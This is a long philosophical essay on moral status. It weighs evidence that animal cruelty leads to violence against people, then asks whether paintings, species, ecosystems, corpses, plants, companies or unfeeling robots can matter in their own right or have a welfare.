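Arnold Arluke and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 1999. They tracked the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals and 153 matched controls. The cases came from prosecutions by the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (MSPCA) between 1975 and 1996. According to the MSPCA's *About the Link*, 70 percent of the abusers had committed other crimes, and abusers were five times as likely as the controls to be violent towards people.

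This finding supports Kant less strongly than it seems to. The abusers were also four times as likely to commit property crimes and three times as likely to get into trouble for drunken or disorderly behavior, and they had more drug offenses. The animal abuse was no more likely to precede a violent offense than to follow one.

The timing is weak evidence either way, because a criminal record only gives the dates of offenses that came to light. A man convicted of assault at twenty and of beating his dog at thirty may have tormented cats at ten. The range of offenses is better evidence, and it favors a general tendency to break rules, which would explain all of them. Kant's explanation, a loss of sympathy, could cover burglary as well as assault, since burglars have victims too, but it doesn't explain the drugs and the drunkenness.

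Glenn Walters came to a similar conclusion in 2013 by pooling earlier studies. Across 14 studies, violent prisoners and patients were more likely than nonviolent ones to have a history of cruelty to animals, but the groups also differed in other ways that could account for this. In a separate set of five studies, cruelty to animals correlated as strongly with nonviolent offending as with violent offending, at least in all-male or mixed-sex samples. Walters described the connection with violence as modest.

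Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics* reports that when people charged with crimes against animals in Chicago police records faced other charges at the same time, these were mostly for drugs or other nonviolent offenses. Many of the animal charges were also for neglect, which can result from forgetfulness and so is not a good test of what cruelty does to people. The Animal Legal Defense Fund has reason to stress the danger to people, but in *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) it too accepts that abusers do not always move on from animals to human beings, and that cruelty is usually one of several antisocial behaviors.

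The causal claim has more support where the cruelty is habitual. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* describes a 1987 review of 15 studies, most of which found no connection between childhood cruelty to animals and later violence. But nine of the ten studies without a clear connection had looked at single acts of violence. In a later survey of 180 prison inmates, those who had repeatedly abused animals when they were younger were more likely to have been repeatedly violent towards people as adults. Perhaps cruelty affects a person's character only when it is repeated many times. About a fifth of children are believed to have taken part in some cruelty to animals, and this would also explain why very few of them become killers. However, a person with violent tendencies will presumably show them often, and towards both animals and people, so the survey does not rule out a shared cause.

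*Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* cites research in which 53 percent of women who had suffered abuse reported cruelty to their pets, compared with 13 percent of women who had not. This large difference is not good evidence that cruelty to pets makes men crueller to women. As *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* explains, abusers may harm a pet to control or punish someone in the family. A man who strangles his wife's cat to frighten her was already willing to be cruel to her. Children in such homes may learn both kinds of violence there.

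Few of these studies measure sympathy, which Kant thought cruelty damages. *Factors that distinguish aggression toward animals from other antisocial behaviors* is an exception, and it used a sample from the general community. Low empathy with animals helped explain why people exposed to the killing of animals as children were more likely to abuse animals. It also distinguished animal abusers from people who had committed other offenses, so it seems that people can offend in other ways without having lost their sympathy for animals. But Kant's claim is about people who do lose sympathy for animals, and this comparison does not show whether they more often keep or lose their sympathy for people.

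### Slaughterhouses and crime

Slaughterhouse workers are useful to study because most of them presumably take the job for the wages rather than because they like hurting animals. If they still become more violent in the job, we can't easily attribute this to a cruel temperament they already had. Upton Sinclair suggested that the work has this effect in his 1905 novel *The Jungle*, where men who crack the heads of cattle all day get into the habit and do the same to their friends and families.

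Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested Sinclair's idea using data from 581 rural US counties between 1994 and 2002. They looked at whether crime in a county rose and fell with the number of people working in its slaughterhouses, allowing for changes in unemployment, poverty, immigration and the number of young men. They made the same comparison for five other industries, including steel forging and industrial laundering, which were broadly similar as places to work but involved no killing.

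An average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, was associated with an increase of about 3 percent in a combined measure of arrest rates. None of the other industries had a significant effect on this measure. But when Fitzgerald and colleagues used a different statistical model to look at particular crimes, the association was positive or negative depending on the crime and the years.

| Crime measure | Change with more slaughterhouse jobs, 1994–1997 | Change with more slaughterhouse jobs, 1994–2002 |
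|---|---|---|
| All arrests | Up | Down |
| Arrests for violent crime | Up | Down |
| Arrests for rape | No significant change | Up |
| Reports of rape | No significant change | Down |
| Arrests for other sex offenses | No significant change | Up |
| Reports of assault | No significant change | Down |

Fitzgerald and colleagues blame the reversal on a change in the official definition of a slaughterhouse. From 1998, it included small businesses that slaughter animals for their owners, and these may have diluted the effect of the big industrial plants. But dilution would normally weaken an association, not reverse it. The newly included businesses also typically employed one to four people, so they should have made little difference to a study that counted workers. It is also odd that arrests for rape went up with slaughterhouse jobs while reports of rape went down.

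The size of the effect is uncertain too. For the earlier period, Fitzgerald and colleagues estimate that each extra worker raises total arrests by about 0.045 percent, and they take this to mean that 4,000 workers would raise them by about 2 percent. But 4,000 successive increases of 0.045 percent would multiply arrests by about six, which is very hard to believe. The researchers also acknowledge that county figures don't identify who committed the crimes, so we can't draw conclusions about the workers themselves. Arrests may rise simply because a growing town hires more police.

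Artz, Orazem and Otto (2005), in *Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities*, studied a similar region at about the same time, comparing changes in 858 rural Midwestern counties between 1990 and 2000. Neither violent crime nor property crime grew significantly faster where the meat industry grew than elsewhere. The estimates were imprecise, so a modest effect is still possible. The National Pork Producers Council paid for part of the work. Artz and colleagues also give an example of why comparisons matter. In Louisa County, Iowa, where people complained about crime near a meatpacking plant, violent crime rose by 56 percent in the 1980s. It rose by 49 percent in the state as a whole, and by an average of 168 percent in seven counties that had lost their plants.

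Recent evidence from Colombia comes much closer to what is needed to show causation. A sanitary reform in 2007 led to the closure of more than 400 slaughterhouses. The government closed them for hygiene reasons and at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the closures from other local changes. *Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) reports that assaults and thefts fell, and stayed lower, in municipalities where every slaughterhouse had closed.

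The study of closures still doesn't isolate the effect of killing animals. A closure changes who works in a town and who passes through it, and the paper allows for an economic explanation alongside one based on violence. The fall in thefts is also a little hard to explain by the idea that killing animals makes people violent. Changes in local work can affect crime even when no animals are involved. Charlton, James and Smith mention earlier findings that sudden changes in the demand for labor sometimes increase crime, but in their study of American counties, more seasonal work on fruit and vegetables was associated with less crime.

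Even a clear result about slaughterhouses would not quite settle the question about cruelty. Kant allowed quick and painless killing, so he could accept that a careful slaughterman stays as kind as ever and still insist that torturing cats makes a boy less kind. If slaughterhouse work does make people aggressive, the cause could be the noise, injuries and exhaustion. We should then improve the working conditions, but the aggression would be little evidence about the effects of cruelty.

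### Robots as a test case

If a robot feels nothing, researchers can use it to study Kant's idea without hurting anyone. They can ask one group of people to abuse the robot and another to treat it politely, then compare how the two groups treat a stranger. Experiments that include this last step are hard to find, and the research on abusing robots is mostly about other questions.

*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) compared 20 Twitter users who had insulted one of two well-known robots with 20 who had written to the robots without insulting them. In 50 other tweets by each person, those who had insulted the robots tended to be abusive too. The evidence about animals is of the same kind and has the same weakness, since rude people may be rude to everyone.

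Many people share Kant's worry. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because it might affect other people or the person being rude. One thought rudeness would become a habit. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating robots, and found that whether people gave a robot moral consideration depended partly on how humanlike it was. Some participants judged the mistreatment by what it suggested about the person's character. But neither study followed anyone who had mistreated a robot to see how they treated people afterwards.

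### What we could learn from a clear answer

The evidence gives social workers a good reason to visit a family whose dog has been beaten, since someone else in the house may be in danger. That would be true even if cruelty to animals were only a sign of cruelty to people and had no effect on anyone's character, but the evidence would then give no reason to spare the dog. The indirect view depends on cruelty to animals being a cause of cruelty to people. At present there is some reason to suspect that it sometimes is, especially when it is repeated, but not enough to say how large the effect might be.

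Better studies could help show how strong this third-party reason is and where it applies. It might be strong for a child who tortures animals every week and almost absent for someone who buys eggs from a company she has never visited. Someone who believes that cruelty violates a duty to oneself, whatever its consequences, would care less about the crime figures but might still want to know how cruelty affects a person's sympathy.

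Studies of whether cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another cannot show whether an animal is a moral patient. If kicking vending machines made people more violent, that would be a reason not to kick them, but it would not make the machines moral patients. And if crabs feel pain, boiling them alive hurts them just as much whether or not it affects how cooks treat other people.

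## Can something matter in its own right when nothing is good for it?

An animal's pain is bad for the animal, but nothing is bad for a painting. Even so, many people think there is a reason not to burn a great painting that nobody will ever see again. This reason isn't for any person's sake, but it doesn't follow that it is for the painting's sake.

Frances Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* (2007) distinguishes a thing's counting *in its own right* from our acting *for its own sake*. A thing counts in its own right if it gives us a reason to limit what we do to it, apart from any other consideration. A work of art or a tree may count in this way, because preserving it may itself be a reason not to destroy it. But Kamm thinks we can act for a thing's own sake only if it is capable of sentience or consciousness. Delon (2014), in *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, illustrates her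 distinction with the example that carrying a bird out of a burning building does the bird a favor, while carrying out a painting preserves it without doing it a favor.

### Two distinctions in goodness

People who think that a painting or a wilderness matters in its own right often say that it has "intrinsic value". Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, calls it a commonplace of environmentalism that there are intrinsic values in nature. Korsgaard (2012) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983.

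Intrinsic value is value a thing has in itself, while extrinsic value comes from some other source. Final and instrumental value differ in how we value the thing. Valuing it as an end gives it final value, and valuing it as a means to something else gives it instrumental value. People often contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental", but these words belong to different distinctions, and a thing's value could be both extrinsic and final.

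Delon collects several examples. Korsgaard suggests that a gorgeously enamelled frying pan might be valuable as an end because it is rare. Shelly Kagan thinks the same of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, although a physically identical pen would be worth very little. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

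Someone could object that we value Lincoln's pen for the sake of something else, namely the end of slavery. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) describes such an attitude. Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, neither as a means to anything nor for its own sake. Langton concludes that "end" and "means" do not cover all the ways we value things. She also notes that what people value can differ from what has value. Penicillin was useful long before anyone knew about it, and a child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake when, in Langton's view, it has no value at all. So a collector's devotion to Lincoln's pen does not prove that the pen has final value.

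Even if the pen does have final value, that doesn't settle whether anyone could preserve it on the pen's behalf. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post about Korsgaard's paper, draws a distinction very close to Kamm's. It accepts that we can value a memento non-instrumentally, because it connects us to someone we care about, but treats having a reason on the memento's behalf as a separate matter.

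### Can relationships give something moral status?

Delon uses extrinsic final value to challenge Jeff McMahan's view that only a being's intrinsic properties can give it moral status. McMahan's thought is that moral status gives reasons to everyone, whereas a relationship gives reasons only to the people in it. Delon's argument has four premises:

1. Anything that has moral status has final value.
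2. Its moral status depends on the same properties as its final value.
3. Some final value depends on extrinsic properties, such as rarity or history.
4. Some of the things with this kind of final value have moral status.

Delon concludes that the moral status of some things depends partly on extrinsic properties. His main example is vulnerability, which depends on a person's surroundings, unlike the fragility of a vase, which depends on what the vase is made of. He thinks young children's great vulnerability gives reasons to everyone, not only to their parents, because society as a whole ought to make sure that somebody cares for them.

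The example supports less than Delon wants. We have a stronger reason to fetch a toddler playing beside a canal than an adult in the same place, because the toddler is in more danger. This explanation works even if the two have the same moral status. Vulnerability may affect how easily others can harm a being without affecting how much that harm matters. Someone who holds this view can accept that Lincoln's pen has extrinsic final value and still reject Delon's second premise.

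Delon holds that only a being with a welfare can have moral status, because nothing else can be harmed or benefited. Final value is therefore not enough. The *Mona Lisa* has final value, and people who let it rot would fail to do what they ought to do *concerning* the painting, but in his view they owe it nothing.

Extrinsic final value also affects how we should test for third-party reasons. With the neighbour's dog, we imagined that the neighbour didn't exist and checked whether there was still a reason not to kick the dog. If we imagine that Lincoln never existed, his pen becomes an ordinary pen and the reason to preserve it disappears, but that doesn't show that the reason was for Lincoln's sake. We should instead imagine that nobody stands to gain or lose anything from the pen, while keeping its history the same.

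### Two worlds that nobody sees

G. E. Moore thought that beauty could have value even if nobody ever saw it. Henry Sidgwick had claimed that no one would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replied with two imaginary worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, all in perfect proportion. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Nobody ever lives in either world or could see it. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we should produce it rather than the ugly one if we could. He called this the "method of isolation", because we find out whether a thing has value by considering whether it would be good if it existed quite alone.

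It is hard to consider the two worlds without an observer, as Moore asks. When I picture them to compare them, I imagine myself seeing the sunsets and smelling the filth. Moore describes the ugly world as containing everything that is "most disgusting to us", which makes our reactions part of the description. I may prefer the experience of the first world rather than the world itself.

Moore came to doubt his conclusion. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) traces the change. In 1903, Moore already thought that unseen beauty was worth very little compared with someone's consciousness of beauty. By 1912, it seemed to him that nothing could be intrinsically good without some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942, he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. This doesn't refute the original argument, but that argument depends on how the two worlds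 strike us, so it is weaker if they stopped striking Moore that way.

Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, rejects the conclusion. She holds that everything good is good because it is good *for* someone, usually a human being or another animal. In her view, goodness began with life, so Moore's two worlds contain nothing good or bad if nothing lives in them.

Korsgaard's argument is partly about what "good for" means. Moore thought that "good for you" could mean only that a thing is good in itself and you have it, or that your having it is a good state of affairs. Korsgaard points out that a carrot is good for a rabbit and not for a cat. If the carrot were simply a good thing to have, it would be good for the cat too. Friendship is good for people, but not for a solitary animal such as a tortoise. What is good for an animal depends on its nature, which Moore's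 first account leaves out. Against the second, Korsgaard says it is good that I have friends because friends are good for me.

This is a convincing account of carrots and friendship, but someone could accept it and still think that the beauty of an empty world is good in some other way. Even if carrots are not good in themselves, something else might be. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that all goodness has the same explanation, and a defender of unseen beauty will not grant it.

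Korsgaard also considers two worlds, one full of happy people and the other full of entirely different people who are miserable. Nobody exists in both, so there is no particular person for whom the happy world is better. Korsgaard thinks we can compare the two only by asking which one we should create if we could. Her answer is the happy one, because a creator has a duty to do as well as possible by whoever gets created. This answer doesn't help with Moore's worlds, where nobody gets created, but it does draw attention to the fact that his question about which world we should produce also involves someone who has to choose. If we learned that a creator had chosen the heap of filth when a beautiful world would have been no more trouble, we might think badly of him whether or not we thought unseen beauty had value.

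### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man to survive the collapse of the world system, who goes about destroying every living thing he can, animal or plant, "but painlessly if you like". Routley thought this was clearly wrong, even though the last man has no other people left to harm. He used the example against what he took to be a basic principle of Western ethics, that people may do as they like provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves.

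Lamb distinguishes two conclusions. If the last man acts wrongly and the principle permits what he does, the principle is false. The further conclusion is that the living things he destroys have final value. Routley did not draw it in 1973, though later writers often say the example shows it.

The example is also a poor test of whether something without a welfare can matter, because the last man kills animals, and even a painless death may deprive an animal of good years. Limiting him to plants would help only if plants have no welfare, which some philosophers dispute. It would be better to have him burn the paintings in a museum. The philosopher Stanley Benn described a similar case in 1974. He called it plausible that if the human race were certain to perish next Christmas Day, people who care about art would feel additional regret if some of the greatest works perished too. But he admitted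 that he couldn't conclusively show that our concern for art goes beyond the pleasure it gives people.

One reply is that we are reacting to the last man's character. He seems to be destroying things for no good reason, and we would dislike that in anyone. Routley tried to answer this with a second example, in which the last people are very numerous and know that radiation has made them infertile. They kill the wild animals humanely, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They think they have good reasons for this, perhaps just to meet reasonable needs. Routley thought that they too behave badly, but this is much less obvious, because feeding people is a good reason to farm land. When J. Baird Callicott retold the story in 1979, he had the last people act out of bitterness, which, as Lamb notes, restores the bad motive that Routley had deliberately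 removed.

Suppose instead that lightning burns down the museum a week after the last person dies. I suspect that many people would find this less troubling than the last man's arson, and that some would not mind it at all. Now suppose the same storm sets fire to a forest and a deer burns to death. The deer's pain is as bad as if someone had started the fire. So the last man's character probably explains a good part of our reaction to him, and we can't use that reaction to measure what the paintings are worth. But his character may not explain all of it, since someone can regret the lightning fire with nobody to blame. We also still have to say what is wrong with burning paintings if they give us no reason to spare them.

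Another reply appeals to imaginary spectators. Routley considered forbidding acts that would harm other people "were they placed in the environment", though he called the idea "none too adequate". This rule would forbid us to pour poison into a lake on a planet that no living thing will ever reach, because someone who drank from the lake would die. That seems too strict, since imaginary people lose nothing. Imaginary spectators are more useful for explaining our feelings about the last man, since we may be picturing ourselves in the ruins when we think about him.

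Don Mannison, another early critic, held that a world without anyone to value things is a world without value. He also complained that Routley's example relies only on intuition, which leaves us with nothing to say to people who don't share it. The example of the man who beats an ownerless bird to death has the same problem to some extent, but there we can point to the bird's pain and say why it is bad for the bird. Someone who thinks that unseen paintings matter can point only to their beauty. The intuition that they matter is common enough to count as some evidence, but it is weaker than our evidence that animal suffering matters.

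### A painting, a species, an ecosystem and a corpse

Some writers use "moral patient" narrowly, for beings we can help or respect for their own sakes, while others use it widely, for anything that counts in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that questions of moral status arise for trees, species, ecosystems and even mountains. The table applies both uses to four cases. Its last column assumes that the reasons people give are genuine.

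| Thing | Is anything good for it? | Reason people give for protecting it | Moral patient on the narrow use? | Moral patient on the wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | No | Its beauty or its history | No | Yes |
| Species | Probably not, though many things are good for its members | Its rarity and its long history | Probably not | Yes |
| Ecosystem | Disputed | Its wildness, diversity or beauty | Only if it has a good of its own | Yes |
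| Corpse | No, though some things may be good or bad for the person who died | Respect for that person | No | Only if the body itself merits respect |

We do say that damp is bad for a painting. Korsgaard notes that we also say cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner, and nobody thinks an air conditioner has a welfare. In both cases, we are talking about whether the thing will stay in the condition people want.

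It is easy to confuse a species with its members. Poachers who shot the last mountain gorillas would harm each of those gorillas, but Delon thinks the species itself arguably cannot be harmed. A species can also survive in great numbers while its members live badly, as chickens do on many farms. Rarity gives us a separate reason to protect a species, because each gorilla has as much to lose whether there are ten gorillas or a million, but the species is in much more danger when there are ten.

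Ecosystems are a harder case because some people think they do have a good of their own. In 1949, Aldo Leopold proposed judging actions by whether they help keep a community of living things whole, stable and beautiful. Suppose algae spread over a lake and the fish die. This is bad for the fish and good for the algae. To say that it is bad for the *lake*, we need a standard that doesn't simply favor the fish or the people who used to swim there. Stability may not be that standard, because a lake full of algae can stay that way for a long time. If someone did find a suitable standard, and things really could go better or worse for the lake itself, our reasons to protect it could be based on its welfare.

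A corpse differs from the other three because it was the body of someone who had a welfare. Suppose a hermit dies without friends or family, and a hiker who finds the body uses it for target practice. Most people would be appalled, even if nobody else ever found out. Nothing is bad for the corpse, but the hiker seems to show disrespect for the hermit. Feinberg thought some of a person's interests, such as an interest in their reputation, survive their death. If so, the hiker may set back one of the hermit's interests, but then the moral patient is the hermit, not the corpse. Those who think nothing can be good or bad for the dead can still say we should respect the body because of whose body it was. We would then value it much as Rudolph values his wedding ring, for the sake of something else but not as a means. On that view, a corpse doesn't count in its own right, and it isn't a moral patient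 even in the wide sense.

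## What has a welfare, and does every welfare count?

Oil is good for an engine, water is good for an oak, and play is good for a dog, but "good for" doesn't seem to mean the same thing in each case. Running an engine without oil harms its owner, whereas a dog that never gets to play is itself worse off. The oak is harder to classify because a drought can kill it whether or not anyone owns it, but it doesn't feel thirst.

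Feinberg said that the Taj Mahal has no good of its own, and he would say the same of the engine. He thought that interests consist of wants, aims, urges and similar tendencies, and that mere things have none. He excluded plants too, even though his list of these tendencies included unconscious drives and even directions of growth, which would seem to cover the oak. He did so because he thought that the desires and aims behind an interest presuppose something like belief.

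Simmons (2011), in *Do Embryos Have Interests?*, agrees that only beings capable of desire can have interests, but says nobody had properly explained why. Bonnie Steinbock, who built on Feinberg's account, had argued that nothing can matter *to* a being that lacks consciousness. Someone who thinks water is good for an oak can accept this and still ask why something must matter to the oak to be good for it.

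Simmons treats "good for" as an evaluation, so we need to explain where the value comes from. If a being has desires, this is fairly easy to explain, because wanting something involves a positive feeling towards it. But people also want things that are bad for them, so Simmons appeals to what a being is *capable* of wanting. A man who is suicidal after a failed relationship still has an interest in living, because he could want to live. Simmons accepts that the adult's life is the embryo's future, but denies that this future has any value for the embryo, because an embryo can't want anything. The baseball player Justin Verlander presumably enjoys his job, but Simmons finds it absurd to say that playing baseball was good for the embryo he grew from.

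The baseball example is persuasive, but the argument behind it has two gaps. First, something might be good for an oak because of how oaks live and grow, rather than because of any desire. Second, suppose a brain injury leaves a woman unable to want anything for a month, but she will then recover completely. Killing her during that month seems very bad for her. Simmons could answer that she had desires before the injury and the embryo never did, but then her present capacities are not all that matters.

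On Korsgaard's account in *Animal Selves and the Good*, the engine, the oak and the dog can all be seen as having a function. Whatever helps a thing perform its function is good for it in what she calls the functional sense. A whetstone is good for a knife because knives are for cutting. Following Aristotle, she thinks the function of living things can be seen as keeping themselves and their kind in existence. Rain is then good for a plant much as a whetstone is good for a knife, except that a plant, unlike a knife, maintains its own ability to function.

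For Korsgaard, animals differ from plants because they find their way around by perceiving things as attractive or repellent. (Sponges don't do this, so she doesn't count them as animals, though biologists do.) Food looks good to a hungry dog, and a larger dog looks frightening. The dog therefore pursues what is functionally good for her as an end, something worth having for its own sake. Korsgaard calls this a *final* good, and she thinks that only goods of this kind might matter morally. An animal can like something that isn't a final good for it. People evolved to crave salt and fat because food might become scarce, and when it never does, satisfying the craving is bad for them.

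Korsgaard considers the objection that it is odd to say organisms have the function of keeping themselves going when nearly all of them age and die, perhaps to the advantage of their species. She replies that functions depend on a point of view. Ageing may be good for my genes, but it isn't good for *me*, the conscious self who has plans and wants to carry them out.

This reply works for people and dogs, but an oak has no point of view to settle the matter. The century plant, for example, grows for many years, flowers once and dies. Flowering could be the best thing that ever happens to it or the worst. Anyone who thinks plants have a welfare needs a way to decide which, and the answer can't just depend on what a botanist cares about.

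### Five theories of welfare

Philosophers have developed theories of welfare mainly with humans in mind. Hedonists hold that your life goes well to the extent that your experiences are pleasant rather than unpleasant. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that you get what you want, or what you would want under the right conditions. Value-fulfilment theories replace wanting with valuing, which normally means judging something worthwhile and being disposed to have certain feelings about it. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and think that at least some of them are good for you whatever your attitude to them. Perfectionists hold that a being does well by developing and using the capacities central to its nature.

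Many philosophers add that what is good for someone has to *resonate* with her, meaning that it can't leave her completely cold. Peter Railton gave a well-known statement of this idea in 1986. Mogensen concludes from it that a being without any feelings has no welfare, because everything leaves such a being cold. By feelings he means pleasant or unpleasant emotions, moods and sensations.

Mogensen tests the idea on Stan, a big-city lawyer who sincerely believes life in a small town near his family would be best for him. Stan knows what living there is like, but whenever he visits he becomes glum, never smiles and struggles to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him. In the philosopher Dale Dorsey's original version of the case, Stan is so burnt out that the prospect of moving doesn't excite him, and Dorsey concludes that Stan can value small-town life without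 feeling anything about it. Mogensen replies that this Stan still has a disposition to enjoy small-town life, which the burn-out is masking.

The glum version of Stan is not the best test of the resonance constraint, because small-town life makes him miserable, and nearly every theory counts misery as bad. The constraint is about things that leave us indifferent, and there it has some appeal. It would be strange to tell someone that stamp collecting is good for her if she could never care about stamps or anything that came of collecting them. But she is a person who cares about other things. A perfectionist might accept the constraint for people and deny that it applies to oaks, because oaks can't care about anything and so can't be indifferent in the way a person can.

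The table gives the results for four cases. The robot plans, repairs itself and pursues its goals, but it has no feelings or experiences.

| Theory | Oak | Honeybee | Company | Unfeeling robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Yes, if it feels pleasure or pain | No | No |
| Desire fulfilment, if desires involve feelings | No | Yes, if it has such feelings | No | No |
| Desire fulfilment, if pursuing a goal is enough | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it has goals of its own | Yes |
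| Value fulfilment | No | Probably not | Probably not | No, if valuing involves feelings |
| Objective list | Only if the list includes something like health | Depends on the list | Perhaps, if achievement is on the list | Perhaps, if knowledge or achievement is on the list |
| Perfectionism | Yes | Yes | Not if only living things have the right kind of nature | Not if only living things have the right kind of nature |
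| Any theory with Mogensen's version of resonance | No | Yes, if it has feelings | No | No |

The robot's welfare depends largely on what a desire is. In one sense, you desire whatever you intentionally act to bring about, and the robot has plenty of such desires. In another sense, to desire something is partly to be disposed to feel good about it. Chris Heathwood argues that the desire-fulfilment theory needs the second sense. We sometimes do things only because we think we ought to, with no warmth towards them, and it is natural to say that we are then acting against our own interests. If we desired, in the relevant sense, everything we aimed at, doing our duty would automatically be good for us.

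Warren Quinn gives an example that supports a similar point, although he was discussing reasons for action, not welfare. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, but he doesn't enjoy it and sees nothing good about it. It is hard to believe that his life goes better each time he succeeds. The unfeeling robot may be rather like him, although a more sophisticated robot could also judge that its goals were worth pursuing, something the man doesn't do.

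It is unclear whether the robot has a welfare under the objective list theory. Friendship and the enjoyment of beauty require feelings. Achievement may require them too, since it takes effort and effort may have to feel hard. Knowledge looks easier for a robot, but it normally requires belief, and Mogensen points out that an artificial mind might have only degrees of confidence and no outright beliefs. This would rule out knowledge only if being 99 percent sure of something can never amount to knowing it.

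Perfectionists can exclude the robot more directly. Thomas Hurka and Richard Kraut both connect a being's nature with its being alive, so on their accounts an oak can flourish but a robot can't. But if flourishing consists in using one's capacities well, it is not obvious why those capacities have to be biological.

### Can a company do well?

People often say that a merger was good for a company. Eric Wiland's *What Is Group Well-Being?* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2022) distinguishes four views of such claims. One is that groups have no welfare, and that talking as if they did is shorthand for talking about their members. This is plausible for a group such as the people waiting outside a Walmart before it opens. Another is that a group's welfare is some mathematical function of its members' welfare, such as the total or the average.

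Neither adding up nor averaging the members' welfare works very well as a measure of a group's welfare. If we add, a large enough crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living counts as better off than a billion people who are flourishing. If we average, one extraordinarily happy person can make a group of a hundred count as better off than a second group, even though each of the other 99 is worse off than everyone in the second group.

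On the remaining views, a group's welfare can depend partly or entirely on something other than its members' welfare. A company's welfare might consist in its profits, its market share or its success at making widgets. A plague would then be bad for the staff because it makes them ill and bad for the company because it halts production. Wiland finds it plausible that the welfare of some for-profit companies does not depend directly on the welfare of the people in them.

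Suppose this is correct, and the owners of a profitable bakery decide to retire. They pay everyone they owe, the staff move to better jobs, and the customers prefer the new bakery across the road. Closing is still about the worst thing that could happen to the old company. But very few people would think the owners have any reason to keep it open for the company's sake. Korsgaard believes that things can be good for an organization but that all such value must depend on value for individual creatures, which would explain why nothing seems lost here. Either the bakery has no welfare in the sense that matters, or its welfare doesn't count.

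### Goodpaster, Taylor and the interests of plants

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), Kenneth Goodpaster argued that every living thing is a moral patient. Felipe reports in *Da considerabilidade moral dos seres vivos* (2006) that Goodpaster thought a genuine environmental ethics could have no other basis, and that he rejected the proposal by Peter Singer and William Frankena that sentience marks the boundary of moral patiency.

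Goodpaster's case against requiring sentience relies partly on biology. Pain helps an animal avoid injury, and pleasure leads it to food and mates. The capacity to feel them evolved because it helps animals survive, so Goodpaster thought it odd to treat the capacity as what matters and the life it protects as unimportant. He also used Feinberg's account of interests to argue against Feinberg's conclusion. If directions of growth can give a being interests, then trees have interests. Goodpaster saw nothing absurd in someone speaking up for a tree's need for sun and water when a developer wants to pave the ground around it.

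The biological argument is weak as it stands. Evolution may have produced pain as a means to survival, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a means. Music may have begun as a way to attract mates, but people who don't want to attract anyone still have good reason to listen to it. The argument about interests is better, because Feinberg needed to explain why an oak's direction of growth gives it no stake in anything.

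Handwashing kills many bacteria, but Goodpaster did not think we should stop doing it. He distinguished whether a being counts at all from how much it counts, and he accepted that people can't act on every claim they acknowledge, since they have to eat. Critics can ask what his view adds if the interests of bacteria never change what we ought to do, since giving those interests a tiny weight is then hard to distinguish from giving them none.

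The best test is a case where nothing else is at stake. Suppose you are in an abandoned greenhouse due to be demolished in a year. A common weed is wilting in a pot, no insect lives on it, and nobody will ever see it again. You are about to pour away a bottle of water. On Goodpaster's view, you have a reason to pour it into the pot. Many people would, perhaps out of habit or because they like plants. It is much less clear that someone who poured the water down the drain would be ignoring anything she ought to have considered.

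Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) gives a more systematic version of the view. Taylor calls each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that everything it does, inside and out, tends towards its own survival, growth and reproduction. In his terms, a butterfly has a good of its own. Once we understand its life cycle, we can say what helps it and what harms it, even if we hesitate to say that it prefers anything.

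Taylor thought that knowing what is good for a butterfly does not settle whether people ought to care about it. He argued that they will come to care if they adopt an outlook on which humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species and are not superior to them. He believed that a rational and well-informed person would find this outlook acceptable. But someone could know all the relevant biology, give up any belief in human superiority and still exclude oaks because they think that only beings with experiences matter.

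### Basl and the interests of artefacts

In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), John Basl asks what could make anything good for an organism without a mind. An oak turns its leaves to the light, but it also casts shade and eventually rots. We need some reason to say that it has an interest in light but not in casting shade or rotting.

Basl thinks the most promising answer appeals to natural selection. Oaks have leaves that turn to the light because ancestral trees with such leaves left more descendants. Turning to the light is therefore what the leaves are *for*, and anything that helps the tree achieve ends like this is good for it. The shade is only a side effect. This answer would also settle the question about the century plant, since natural selection favored plants that flowered even though flowering killed them.

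But artefacts also have the features they have because of selection. A saw has teeth because earlier saws with teeth cut better, and manufacturers kept the design. The teeth are for cutting, just as the oak's leaves are for catching light. So Basl argues that whatever gives the oak interests also gives the saw interests. If the interests of things that aren't conscious count, we have a reason, for the saw's sake, not to let it rust. Basl finds that unbelievable and concludes that such interests don't count.

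Taylor would reply that a saw's purpose comes from us, whereas an oak pursues ends of its own. But it is hard to see why the source of a thing's ends should matter so much. If scientists assembled an oak from chemical ingredients to stand on a film set, water would be just as good for it as for an oak that grew naturally.

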